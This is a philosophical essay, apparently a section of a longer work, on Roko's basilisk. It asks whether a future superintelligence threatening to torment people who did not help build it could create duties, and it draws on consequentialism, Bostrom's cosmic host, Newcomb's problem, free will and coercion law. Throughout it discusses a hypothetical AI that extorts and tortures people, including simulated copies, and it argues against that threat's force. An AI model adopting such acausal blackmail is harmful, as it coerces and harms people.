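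Darwall explains obligation, authority and accountability in terms of one another, so someone who doubts all of them may find his account circular. But it fits ordinary cases well. If Alice refused, Bob could call her reckless, but it would be odd for him to feel wronged. Her refusal might still wrong somebody else.

### Counting the consequences

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, so a threat can change what someone ought to do by changing the consequences. Suppose a robber tells a bank cashier he will shoot a customer unless she opens the till. She ought to open it, and most people who reject consequentialism would agree. But her duty comes from the need to protect the customer's life. The customer's family might blame her if she refused, but the robber could not complain, because she owes him no duty to open the till.

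So a threat can create a duty to do what the threatener wants, even though the duty isn't owed to him. The copy of Alice that Bob means to torment could be like the customer. Even if the copy is Alice herself, a utilitarian has to count her suffering as he would anyone else's. If giving up some money would prevent endless torment and had no other effects, Alice ought to give it up.

A threat can create an obligation in this way, but the same reasoning implies that someone who refused out of courage, knowing that only she would suffer, would be doing wrong. That is awkward, because we normally think people may accept harm to themselves, and many moral theories allow it. A consequentialist could say that Alice acted wrongly without saying that anyone should blame her.

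The larger difficulty is that helping Bob has other effects, one of which is to reward the threat. In the earlier example, a million people had understood the threat, and Bob broke even if 100,000 of them helped. Suppose that if at least that many help, he keeps the policy and torments everyone who didn't. People's choices then affect his policy in the ordinary way, because he settles it after they have lived and chosen.

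Alice doesn't know how many of the others will help, so suppose she treats every number from 0 to 999,999 as equally likely. There is a 90% chance that at least 100,000 others will help. In that case Bob keeps the policy whatever she does, and her help prevents one torment, her own. But there is a one in a million chance that exactly 99,999 others will help. Her help then makes the policy worthwhile, and Bob torments the 900,000 people who refused. The expected harm to them is one millionth of 900,000 torments, or 0.9, which equals the expected benefit to her. If helping also requires even a small sacrifice, refusing is better overall.

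| How many others Alice thinks will help | Expected torments prevented by helping | Expected torments caused by helping |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000, for certain | 1 | 0 |
| Any number equally likely | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Any number from 50,000 to 149,999 equally likely | 0.5 | 9 |

The verdict therefore depends on what Alice knows about other people. If she is sure that the policy will stand without her, the calculation still favours helping. If she thinks it might fail without her help, helping is much worse. Refusal also looks better if other people reason as she does, because her decision is then good evidence of theirs. If they all refuse, Bob has no reason to punish anyone.

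The severity of the torment doesn't change these comparisons for a consequentialist, who counts other people's suffering as well as her own. If the punishment is a thousand times worse for Alice, it is also a thousand times worse for the people she exposes to it, so both columns of the table grow by the same factor.

Helping may also affect whether Bob exists at all. He has a motive to threaten people only if their help would make him more likely to exist, or make him exist sooner or with more power. If it makes him more likely to exist, it also makes it more likely that he will torment people. Suppose that 700,000 people refuse to help. A helper who raises the chance of Bob's existence by more than 1 in 700,000 then causes more expected torment to others than she prevents for herself. Few individual donors could have that much influence, but a leading researcher might. This objection is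 weaker if helping only makes Bob exist sooner, because that may not add any victims.

A defender of the obligation could also count the lives that a benevolent superintelligence would save, which might outweigh the torment. Whether those lives create a duty to build advanced AI is a separate question. But anyone who wants to save them has a reason to build an agent that does so without torturing anyone. That is the best option, and a consequentialist who compares helping Bob only with doing nothing overlooks it.

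### Norms among distant agents

The arguments so far concern a single threatener. Some writers have suggested that advanced agents across the universe might share norms that could affect what we ought to do. Bostrom (2024) gives the most developed version in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. They could be galactic civilisations, gods, or the makers of a simulation in which we live. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, and he allows that humans might create one.

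Bostrom argues that we would have prudential reason to respect the host's norms if how we act affects what happens to us. He also suggests three possible grounds for a moral reason:

- The norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality consists in.
- We might owe the host the sort of deference that a guest owes to the rules of a house.
- The host might simply know more about morality than we do.

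He adds that the host may want us to build superintelligence, and that it would probably dislike delays that made it much more likely that we never would. It would be less troubled if a leading developer stopped for six months to check its safety mechanisms than by a worldwide moratorium, which might become permanent.

Bostrom's host wants a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", one that is cooperative and respects the interests of others. An agent that tortured people for not funding it would be a poor candidate, unless the host's norms allowed such torture. This distinguishes the argument from the basilisk, though it can look like a respectable version of it because powerful beings want a superintelligence and we have reason to build it.

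The comparison with a guest doesn't help Bob either. In another of Bostrom's examples, you share a sleeping compartment on a train with people who want the window open. You may have reason to respect their wishes even if you are strong enough to impose your own. That reason can't come from their power, because they are the weaker party. A considerate guest also follows odd house rules, but nobody thinks she must obey a host who threatens to lock her in the cellar.

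Deferring to the host's moral knowledge raises the same difficulty that Alice had with Bob's advice. Bostrom acknowledges that, without direct communication, we may be able to learn the host's moral views only through our own moral thinking. If our best moral thinking leads us to condemn torture as a way of raising money, that is some evidence that the host condemns it too.

If the host's norms partly constitute morality, power might influence morality more directly. Bostrom mentions that more powerful civilisations might get more votes on what the norms are, and says we shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. The Euthyphro objection then returns. If the strongest agents favoured extortion, would extortion be right? Idealising the norms would help, but only by excluding preferences we already have reason to think are bad.

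The proposal is also very speculative. The LessWrong post *What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether the proposal is mostly unfalsifiable, and objects that it rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want and whether they would come to think alike. Bostrom presents his proposal as a draft that leaves out many relevant considerations.

In 2023, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about how agents can cooperate by reasoning about each other, argued that people worry too much about bargains with one particular distant agent, such as the basilisk. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a whole society of agents could broadly agree on if each reasoned about what the others would accept. He calls the result acausal normalcy. He expects it to look a lot like ordinary decency, and thinks moral philosophers have roughly been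 working it out all along.

Critch's main example is respect for boundaries, by which he means getting consent before entering someone's body, home or territory. He doesn't work out a rule about extortion, but this norm would seem to count against it, since Bob wants to control Alice's life without her consent. Critch also suggests that we can promote the norms we favour by refusing certain kinds of trade, which is close to a refusal policy. And he expects agents to prefer norms they can discover in the time available, so it would be strange for them all to agree on a secret duty to fund Bob that only readers of one forum know about.

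One reader of Critch's proposal replied that an agent sure of its own supremacy would have little interest in cooperating with anyone. The same reader thought the norms of powerful beings should perhaps count for more, and wondered whether we ought to help such beings come into existence, but couldn't say which ones. The first point is a fair worry about how far the norms in Critch's proposal would protect us. Critch accepts that AI systems wouldn't automatically follow them, so Bob might ignore them and torment Alice anyway. But because he would then be breaking the norms, he could hardly appeal to them to show that she owed him help.

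### Whether knowing about the basilisk creates a duty

Popular accounts often claim that knowing about the threat creates the duty. *Roko's basilisk* (2024), an article in the online magazine Mindplex, claims that "mere knowledge" of the possibility of such an AI "introduces a moral obligation", because people who know and do nothing might face punishment. The article later calls a similar reading naive and asks whether the possibility of punishment implies a duty. As it stands, the claim makes the same mistake as Austin's definition, since it infers an obligation from the chance of suffering for disobedience.

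Knowledge can change what people ought to do. If you learn that a child is drowning in the pond beside you, you ought to pull her out, while someone who has no idea she is there does nothing wrong by walking past. But Alice has learned that Bob will hurt her unless he gets his way, not that somebody needs her help. If knowing this gives her any duty, it could just as well be a duty to stop people building him, which is roughly what Roko concluded.

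In Geach's example, a No Parking notice tells you about the city's regulation even if you believe that a neighbour put it up because he dislikes cars. The regulation binds you even though you don't recognise the city's authority behind the notice, but only because the city has the authority to regulate parking. If the neighbour really had put the notice up, you would still be free to park there. Perhaps anyone who has read about the basilisk has received notice in the same way, whatever they think of it, but this would support the popular claim only if the basilisk had the authority to impose the obligation.

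The popular claim may appeal to people partly because knowledge removes excuses. Hobbes says that a ruler must make laws known clearly enough to "take away the excuse of ignorance". A driver who has seen the sign can't plead that she didn't know. But she needs an excuse only because she broke a valid rule. If Alice had no duty to help Bob, she doesn't need an excuse for not helping him.

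## Whether a predictable person is free enough to be blamed

Even if Alice had a duty to help Bob, she might still have an excuse for not helping. Bob's threat works only on people whose choices he can calculate, and it seems odd to blame someone for a choice that another agent could calculate.

The excuse is that Alice is never both under threat and to blame. If she is free, Bob can't predict what she will do, so his threat fails. If he can predict her, she couldn't have done otherwise, so nobody can justly blame her.

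The dilemma depends on the assumption that nobody can predict a free choice. The conclusion that Alice is innocent also depends on a second assumption, that people can be blamed only if they could have done otherwise. Philosophers have disputed both.

### How accurate the predictor must be

Newcomb's problem suggests that a predictor can be useful with much less than perfect foresight, so a little freedom might not be enough to defeat Bob. Let *a* be the chance that the predictor is right, whichever choice you make. If you take only the opaque box, you can expect *a* × $1,000,000. If you take both, you get $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when it is wrong, so you can expect *a* × $1,000 + (1 − *a*) × $1,001,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − *a* × $1,000,000. Taking one box is worth more when 2,000,000 × *a* is greater than 1,001,000, which means *a* must be above 0.5005.

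| Accuracy | Expected from one box | Expected from both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

These are conditional expected values, which treat your choice as evidence of what is in the box. A causal decision theorist ignores that evidence and takes both boxes at any accuracy. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who published the problem in 1969, presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate. Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), replies that he wouldn't. He also describes a similar choice in which the temptation is one extra minute out of prison and the larger prize is a million minutes, which lowers the threshold accuracy to 50.00005%.

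A predictor has to be accurate for each choice separately. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, someone who always predicts "both" will be right 99% of the time without knowing anything about anyone. In *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, Craig (1987) reports a related objection from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Even if most people took both boxes when the predictor said they would, the predictor may not have foreseen most of the choices to take one. Similarly, if Bob assumed that everybody refuses, he could have an excellent record without any insight into Alice.

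But Bob may not need to predict what Alice herself will do. On the earlier figures, his policy benefits him if it raises the share of people who help from 1% to more than 10%, and he doesn't have to know which people will help. An insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will crash next year without making any of them less free in how they drive. So even if Alice's freedom did make her unpredictable, Bob's threat could still work.

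### Whether prediction excludes free choice

*Decision theory when you can't make decisions*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, defends the assumption behind the dilemma. The poster claims that you don't have free will over an act if something can predict it better than chance however hard you try to prevent that. Predicting that you will get out of bed tomorrow doesn't show that you lack free will, because you aren't trying to falsify the prediction. But suppose someone bets you $100,000 that he can predict each day which side of the bed you will get out of the next morning, and be right more than 75% of the time over a month. If he wins, the poster concludes, you weren't choosing the side freely.

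On this view, Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical only because people imagine a free choice in a set-up that rules it out. If you are free, you can trick the predictor, so you should take both boxes. If you aren't, you have no decision to make, and you can only hope to be the sort of person who takes one box.

The bet shows that you lack an ability, but perhaps only the ability to be unpredictable. Someone who loses at rock, paper, scissors slightly more often than chance has still chosen every throw herself. The poster's test would make her free when she plays a child and unfree when she plays a clever machine, even if she chose in the same way. She could pass the test by rolling a die to pick her throws, but that would hardly give her more control.

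Some commenters objected that the poster had built the conclusion into the definition of free will. One compared people to calculators, which all display 83 when asked for 71 + 12, even though they don't communicate. The sum determines what they display, just as your own reasoning determines what an accurate predictor will say about you. The poster replied that it is meaningless to discuss whether a calculator *should* display 83 or 84. That is true, but Alice, unlike a calculator, can consider reasons for what she does, including keeping her money.

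Another comment points out that a predictor has to keep the prediction from you, or you could defy it. If somebody tells you that you will choose 5, you can choose 6 to spite them. So a correct prediction doesn't force you to do anything.

According to Craig, some philosophers have drawn the same fatalistic conclusion as the poster. Don Locke argued that once an infallible predictor has made a prediction, you can't make a different choice, just as the predictor can't make a different prediction. Craig replies that this shows only that you *will not* choose otherwise, not that you *could not*. If you had been going to choose otherwise, the prediction would have been different. He quotes James Cargile's remark that the player "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice". This reply seems plainly right if the predictor is fallible, but infallible predictors are a harder case, for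 reasons that come from theology.

Alice also has reason to want Bob to predict her, because her policy of refusing removes his motive for threatening her only if he can tell that she has it. If he can't, he has to treat her as an average person, and he may threaten her because average people give in. Isaac Asimov, whom Craig also quotes, said that he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, though he was almost certain that he would lose the million. Unlike Asimov, Alice benefits if her defiance is predicted, because Bob then has less reason to threaten her.

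### Whether determinism removes alternatives

People often respond to an accusation by saying they couldn't help it or had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces both excuses to the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently.

A good prediction of what someone will do doesn't show that they had no alternative. *John Martin Fischer on the Puzzle of Theological Fatalism* (Hunt, 2017) gives the example of Smith, who knows his neighbour Jones's habits so well that he knows Jones will mow his lawn tomorrow. Jones could presumably still leave it unmown. To show that Alice had no alternative, someone defending her excuse needs to explain *why* Bob can predict her. The obvious explanation is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of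 nature together settle everything that happens.

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which Hunt quotes, is the best-known argument that determinism leaves us no alternatives. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so their consequences, including what we do now, aren't up to us either. For example, if the laws and the state of the world in 1800 entail that Alice will keep her money, it is hard to see how she could give it away.

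Some compatibilists reply that Alice could have given the money as long as she would have given it if she had wanted to. That can be true even in a deterministic world. But a man terrified of spiders might be unable to want to pick one up, even though he would pick one up if he wanted to. Few philosophers now accept this account of ability. Other compatibilists say that Alice doesn't need the power to change 1800. They say that if she had given the money, the past or the laws of nature would have been slightly different, just as the prediction would have been different in Craig's reply to Locke. Philosophers still disagree about whether that amounts to a real ability to give the money.

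The consequence argument has no premise about prediction. If determinism removes alternatives, it removes them for everyone, including people who died before anybody thought of Bob. If that excused Alice for keeping her money, it would also excuse every thief and murderer.

Bob's success also wouldn't show that determinism is true. Leslie lists several obstacles to predicting a person from an exact physical model. Scanning a brain in enough detail would seemingly destroy it, quantum physics limits what anyone can measure, and tiny differences between two situations can quickly grow into large ones. If a real agent predicted Alice successfully, it would more likely rely on her character and habits, as Smith does with Jones, and that doesn't require determinism.

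### Blame without alternatives

The second assumption behind the dilemma is that blame requires the ability to do otherwise. According to Vihvelin's *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, both compatibilists and incompatibilists accepted this until Harry Frankfurt attacked it. Frankfurt's *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969) describes situations in which something makes it impossible for a person to act otherwise but plays no part in bringing about what he does.

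A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of John Martin Fischer's essays gives a later version of Frankfurt's example. Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for anyone but the Democrat, the chip will make him decide to vote for the Democrat. Jones decides on his own to vote for the Democrat, so the chip does nothing. He seems just as responsible for his vote as he would be without the chip, though he couldn't have voted for anyone else.

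A common objection starts from the fact that the chip has to predict Jones's decision from some earlier sign. If the sign guarantees how he will vote, his decision is already determined, and an incompatibilist will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, he might show the right sign and still vote for someone else, so he has an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have devised more elaborate cases to avoid this objection.

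Even so, the example separates what makes an act unavoidable from what explains it. If Bob's predictive powers somehow made Alice's refusal unavoidable, they still wouldn't explain it, just as the idle chip doesn't explain the act in the example. She refuses because she thinks the machine is dangerous or because she wants the money for something else.

Fischer accepts the consequence argument but denies that it threatens responsibility. He thinks responsibility requires what he calls guidance control. Cyr and Tognazzini (2024), in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, set out the theory that he developed with Mark Ravizza. The act must come from the person's own way of making decisions, and that way of deciding must meet two conditions:

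- **Regular receptivity.** In an understandable range of possible situations where she has sufficient reason to do otherwise, she would recognise that reason.
- **Weak reactivity.** In at least one of those situations, she would act on it.

Suppose Alice reads Roko's argument, decides that Bob would be a tyrant and spends her money on her sister's rent. Suppose also that, thinking in the same way, she would have seen a reason to give if the appeal had been for malaria nets, or if the machine's designers had ruled out torture, and would have given in at least one of those cases. Alice then has guidance control. She still has it if Bob can work out how she responds to reasons, because that is what he would need to know to predict her. If panic had stopped her from considering any reasons, she would lack guidance control, even if the panic was unpredictable.

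Cyr and Tognazzini discuss a case, adapted from Yishai Cohen, in which an outside fact does seem to affect the result of this test. In a world where people can kill others by willing them to die, and victims can save themselves by willing to survive, Zoe travels back twenty years and tries to kill her younger self. The younger Zoe saves herself. The younger Zoe could not have let herself die, because then the older Zoe would not exist, so she seems to fail the test for guidance control. If the attacker were a stranger, she would pass, even though her mind would be exactly the same.

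Cohen takes this as a problem for Fischer's theory, while Cyr and Tognazzini argue that his objection fails. A predictor doesn't create the same difficulty for Alice. In some possible situations she sees a reason to give and acts on it, and an infallible predictor would then have predicted that she would give.

### Manipulation and desert

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that guidance control is not enough to justify blame. If Peter murders John in a deterministic world, events before Peter's birth had already fixed how he would deliberate and what he would decide. It seems wrong to blame him for something he could not influence.

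Derk Pereboom developed this worry into an argument about manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. In one of his cases, neuroscientists programmed a man called Plum at the beginning of his life so that his reasoning would often be selfish. This determines his decision to kill White, as they intended. Plum can generally regulate his actions by moral reasons, and he isn't acting on an irresistible desire. He appears to satisfy the compatibilist conditions for responsibility, but many people feel that he doesn't deserve blame.

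Pereboom gives four such cases, which range from more radical manipulation to ordinary determinism. He challenges compatibilists to find a relevant difference between any two neighbouring cases. If there is none, and Plum isn't responsible in the first case, nobody is responsible in an ordinary deterministic world.

Some compatibilists accept that the cases are alike and insist that Plum is responsible in all of them. Others look for a difference, such as a manipulator who intended the killing, but critics have devised newer cases without one. Intuitions from the victim's perspective also conflict, since White's family would probably not be satisfied with an explanation of Plum's selfishness.

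Pereboom denies that anyone deserves blame in the sense of basic desert. A person deserves blame in this sense if she deserves it just because she did something she understood to be wrong, whether or not blaming her does any good. He doesn't think indeterminism would help, because if nothing settles which way a decision goes, then the person doesn't settle it either. So if Alice's choices were partly random and Bob could not predict them, she would be no more deserving of blame.

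This kind of scepticism allows for other sorts of responsibility. People can still ask Alice why she kept the money and, if her answer is bad, ask her to reconsider. Pereboom thinks such demands can be justified by the need to protect people, repair relationships and improve character. Someone persuaded by him should stop claiming that Alice deserves blame, but for reasons unrelated to Bob.

### Divine foreknowledge

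Theologians faced a similar dilemma long before anyone imagined a superintelligence. If God already knows that Jones will mow his lawn tomorrow, can Jones leave it? Hunt breaks the argument that he can't into four steps:

1. God believed yesterday that Jones would mow his lawn tomorrow.
2. It is too late for anyone to change what God believed yesterday.
3. God cannot be wrong, so it is also too late for Jones to do anything but mow.
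4. Jones therefore doesn't mow freely.

Followers of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham reject the second step. They point out that some facts about the past still depend on the future. One minute after you board a plane, it isn't yet settled that you boarded two minutes before the doors closed. Perhaps God's past belief about Jones is similarly unsettled until Jones acts.

Hunt doubts this, because what someone believed yesterday seems as settled as whether they threw a party. He imagines that a century ago God carved a message on a distant planet saying that Jones would mow on a certain date. The carving is already there, and God's belief was surely no less real. Hunt agrees with Fischer that Jones can't do otherwise but is still responsible, because God's belief doesn't explain why Jones mows. He disagrees with Fischer about determinism, under which he thinks earlier conditions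 do explain the act completely. Fischer replies that in both cases something outside Jones is sufficient for what he does.

Unlike God, Bob learns about Alice's choice after she makes it, from whatever she left behind. When she chooses, he has no belief about her that she would have to falsify, so the argument from foreknowledge lacks its first step. Augustine compared God's foreknowledge to memory, since remembering something doesn't make it happen. The comparison fits Bob's knowledge almost literally, but it is a little awkward for God's, which comes before the act.

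If truths about the future were enough to remove freedom, they would remove it whether or not anybody ever learned them. Someone might answer that in 2010 it was already true that Bob would one day know what Alice did, but this adds nothing to the claim that it was already true what she would do.

A machine that modelled Alice before she chose would be more like God. Even then, its prediction would prevent her from choosing otherwise only if the machine could not be wrong. If it is fallible, the fact that it made the prediction may be settled, but the prediction could still turn out false.

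### If Alice is already in a simulation

If Alice is an exact copy living in a simulation that Bob runs, and he has a record of what the original Alice did, he may know what the copy will choose before she chooses it. The record is like the carving. If the copying is perfect and the simulation is deterministic, the copy can't depart from the record. On Hunt's view of foreknowledge, the record alone would not excuse her, because it doesn't explain why she refuses. The simulation's determinism might excuse her, as determinism might in the ordinary world.

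If Bob runs the simulation to find out what Alice would do, he has no such record and learns the answer only when she gives it. One comment on the LessWrong post suggests that a predicted person is always in something like this position. On this view, her reasoning runs in several places at once, and she chooses what it concludes but not where it runs.

A larger change is that Bob has made the simulated Alice. If he copied the original's character exactly, her selfishness comes from the original and not from him. If he adjusted her character so that she would refuse, he did to her what the neuroscientists did to Plum. Even someone who thinks Plum is responsible might find it strange for the neuroscientists to be the ones who blame him.

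A simulated Alice also cannot help bring Bob into existence, because he already exists. Her money is part of his program. At worst, she is willing to withhold help she mistakenly thinks she could give, like someone who pulls the trigger of a gun without knowing it is empty. We blame people for that, but only because shooting somebody would have been wrong.

### What control Alice has over Bob's policy

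Alice can influence Bob causally, since he lives later and may read her diary. But one diary is unlikely to change a policy that covers a million people. Leslie describes a kind of control that doesn't depend on causation.

Leslie imagines a deterministic universe that is perfectly symmetrical. Crossing a plain, he comes to what looks like a mirror and finds that he is touching his double, who does whatever he does. When he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills another bird. He doesn't cause the second death, because the double's own arm threw the stone. But he can guarantee it by throwing a stone himself. He calls this "quasi-causing", and he thinks it is as good as causing for getting things done.

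Newcomb's problem works the same way if the predictor uses a computer replica of you that runs faster than you do. By taking both boxes, you quasi-cause the replica to have taken both already, which caused the predictor to leave the opaque box empty. The replica matches you because it has a similar nature, not because any influence travels backwards in time. A poor replica gives you less control, but Leslie thinks you should still take it into account. David Lewis, whose work prompted Leslie's paper, disagreed and would have taken both boxes however good the replica was.

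Leslie restricts quasi-causing to behaviour that comes from similar natures. If one man swallows twenty aspirins to cure himself and another swallows twenty to kill himself, neither quasi-causes what the other does. You also can't quasi-cause the features that make two people alike. If a gene led people both to smoke and to develop a disease, your decision to smoke would not quasi-cause your twin to have the gene or the disease.

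Bob is not a replica of Alice, so she doesn't quasi-cause his policy directly. At most, she quasi-causes what his model of her does, which he may take into account. Her model of Bob might be a crude replica of him, but it would have to match his policy to be useful, and she can't make him merciful by imagining that he is.

Alice may have more control through other people who have read the same argument. Leslie thinks that by voting he might quasi-cause hundreds of similar people to vote. Suppose a million people have understood Bob's threat, and each of the others is two percentage points more likely to refuse if Alice refuses. Her refusal would then be correlated with about 20,000 more, although she causes only her own. Since Bob's policy breaks even at 100,000 helpers, losing another 20,000 might be enough to defeat it.

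Nobody knows whether people's responses to the basilisk are correlated to that extent. Leslie himself warns that telling people to assume many others will act as they do is often bad and even immoral advice. His example, a proposed revolution against a tyrant, closely resembles Alice's situation.

Leslie also suggests that quasi-causal responsibility may be as serious as the ordinary kind. On this view, if he and his double each commit a murder, each has ensured two deaths. This is hard to accept as a claim about blame. The double killed his victim for his own reasons, and he could equally say that he ensured the murder Leslie committed. It seems more reasonable that Leslie should have considered both deaths before he acted, but that his double is to blame for the second. Likewise, Alice may have reason to consider what people like her will do, without being responsible for their choices.

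Predictability need not make those choices any less their own. Leslie imagines several colonels, out of contact with one another, who all refuse a disgusting order. They refuse because they share some basic decency, from upbringing or training, and each can be confident that the others will refuse too. Leslie denies that this makes their decisions unfree, and it would be strange to think less of the colonels because someone who knew them had predicted their refusal.

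### Whether Bob is free

If being predictable excuses Alice, it should also excuse Bob. The scenario requires her to predict what he will do before he does it, so the argument from divine foreknowledge fits him better than it fits her. When Bob decides whether to punish, Alice's belief that he will is a settled fact about the past, and if she could not have been wrong, he can't do otherwise. In reality she could easily be wrong, but anyone who says that a predictable agent can't be blamed can't blame Bob for the threat.

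Bob might say in his defence that he takes no pleasure in tormenting people but is bound by his commitment to do it. This is a poor excuse if he is simply following the policy he thinks best, just as a politician who carries out a cruel election promise can't blame the promise. Bob would also seem to have guidance control, because he would have dropped the policy if it had brought in too little help. The case would be less clear if he could recognise gains and losses but could not see anyone's pain as a reason for anything, because he might then be more like a dangerous animal than a criminal.

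*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes such policies more sympathetically, as something like cooperating with your past self, as when you get up early because you resolved to the night before. But Bob did not exist when Alice made her choice. If he punishes her, he is keeping a resolution that nobody had yet made when it was supposed to influence her.

Bob would have a better excuse if he really couldn't stop. A drunk driver who can't brake in time is still responsible for the crash, because he chose to drink before driving. Bob would likewise be responsible if he had rewritten himself so that he could never relent. But a causal reasoner would have had no motive to do that, so it is more likely that somebody built Bob to punish. That would put him in Plum's position, with programmers in place of the neuroscientists. Compatibilists who blame Plum can blame Bob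 too, provided that he responds to reasons as Plum does. Those who excuse Plum will have to look to Bob's makers for someone to blame.

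## Responsibility for giving in, refusing or spreading the idea

Suppose Alice believes that Bob, a future superintelligence, will torment her unless she helps create him. She can give in, refuse, or tell other people about him, and someone might blame her for any of these. If she gives in, she helps create an agent that torments people. If she refuses, she expects him to torment her or a copy of her. If she tells other people, she may frighten some who would have been happier not knowing.

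### Acting out of fear

People who give in to a threat rarely lack a choice in the literal sense, though they often say they had none. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, such as pushing someone to the floor, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats. Someone who hands over her purse under threat has acted, and for a good reason, unlike the person who is pushed.

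According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Thomas Aquinas held that a man who acts from fear of violence acts voluntarily, unlike a man whom others drag away by force. Hobbes similarly held that promises made out of fear are binding. If they are right, Alice gives her money voluntarily.

A person who gives in to the threat could be blameless because she has an excuse or a justification. She has an excuse if what she did was beyond her control, for example because terror overwhelmed her. She is justified if giving in was permissible in the circumstances, as it is for a cashier who opens the till to save a customer's life. Most people under threat can still think and decide, so they usually need a justification to be blameless.

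### Whether Bob coerces anyone

Coercion is getting someone to act by a threat that leaves them no acceptable alternative. Most modern discussion starts from a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, P (Bob) coerces Q (Alice) into not doing A (keeping her money) if and only if six conditions hold.

| Nozick's condition | Bob and Alice |
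|---|---|
| P aims to keep Q from doing A | Not when Alice chooses, because Bob doesn't exist yet |
| P communicates a claim to Q | No |
| The claim indicates that P will make doing A less desirable for Q | No, because Bob has made no claim |
| Q finds the claim credible | Alice believes in the threat, but she worked it out for herself |
| Q does not do A | Yes, if she gives in |
| Part of Q's reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely | Yes |

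Alice is in much the same state of mind as a victim of coercion, but Bob has done none of the things a coercer does.

A message may not be essential. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's paper, describes his brief treatment of deterrence, where one person arranges things so that another can see that something bad will follow if she acts. The handout suggests that she might then say he forced her not to act, if that was his purpose. For instance, a landowner with an electric fence doesn't have to tell anyone to keep out. But the landowner has built the fence, whereas Bob has arranged nothing by the time Alice makes her choice.

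Joel Feinberg's account of coercion makes the same difficulty clearer, because it requires the coercer to have taken control of the victim's options so that she can no longer both refuse and escape the harm. A gunman does this by blocking the door, but Alice can still refuse and escape the harm if nobody ever builds Bob.

Nozick also thought that people are coerced only if they know that someone has threatened them. In the *Coercion* handout's example, I say "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that I will shoot you. You think I am warning you about a loose rock overhead, so you stop. I have not coerced you, because you stopped only to avoid the rock. But a successful bluff does coerce its victim, even if the bluffer could never have carried out the threat.

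If Bob never exists, Alice's case is stranger than either of these, because there isn't even a bluffer. She is like a woman who leaves her purse on a park bench because she has convinced herself that a sniper is watching. The woman acts out of fear, but nobody has coerced her. Kiener reports that almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or group, not just circumstances.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) offers a two-part test that fits Bob somewhat better. The threatener must propose to make the victim worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Bob's threat, if real, easily meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what he demands. In Kiener's examples, you may not kill somebody to stop a person from trampling your flowers, but you may be entitled to damage a car to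 stop someone from cutting off your arm.

Alice needs an excuse for giving in to Bob only if what she does for him is wrong. Helping to build him may be wrong, but if she could satisfy him by paying for asteroid monitoring, she would have done nothing wrong.

A threat can also wrong its target without reducing her blame for what she does. If someone says he will break your windows unless you kill a stranger, he wrongs you, but he gives you no excuse for the killing. Conversely, nobody has yet interfered with Alice, but she may be so frightened that it would be unfair to blame her.

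### Fear beyond a person's control

Frankfurt's 1973 paper on coercion and responsibility makes the victim's state of mind central. A handout on it from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), illustrates his view with two avalanches. In the first case, a man on a hillside will start an avalanche if a traveller takes the left fork of a road. In the second, the traveller sees that an avalanche will happen naturally if he goes left. In both cases, his desire to live irresistibly moves him to go right, and Frankfurt thinks the traveller acts equally freely. If so, it makes no difference to Alice's responsibility that Bob hasn't spoken to her, or even that he will never exist.

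Frankfurt sets a high standard for coercion. Someone who hands over a wallet because that seems better than a beating has made a reasonable decision and remains responsible for it. He thinks a threat takes away responsibility only if it arouses a motive that the victim can't control. For example, a man with a pathological terror of bees might do anything to avoid a sting, even if he thought it more reasonable to be stung.

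On this view, a reader who calmly calculates the expected torment from refusing and then pays is fully responsible for paying, while a reader who believes she should refuse but whose panic makes her pay is not. This seems right about blame, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers besides Frankfurt think a person must lose control in this way to count as coerced.

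Frankfurt also thinks that a threatener must have the victim in his power. If a robber says "your money or your life" to someone whose magic boots can carry her away at once, he has no power over her. A firm policy of refusal might protect Alice in the same way, if it removes Bob's motive for threatening her. But she may be too frightened to trust such a policy, and it is of little use if she can't bring herself to adopt it.

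The panic would also have to last. A robbery is over in a minute, and most of us can imagine losing control for that long. But Bob wants all of Alice's spare income for the rest of her life, or perhaps a career in AI research. Someone who can plan experiments and manage a team for thirty years is unlikely to have been panicking uncontrollably throughout.

### The law of duress

The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that many American states have drawn on, allows a defence of duress in section 2.09. Defendants can use it if someone coerced them into the offence by using or threatening unlawful force against them or another person. The force or threat must be such that "a person of reasonable firmness" in their situation could not have resisted. They lose the defence if they recklessly put themselves in a situation where duress was probable.

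The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231*, which discusses a similar rule, explains that the law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. Helping to create a dangerous AI may one day be a crime, and Alice may plead duress.

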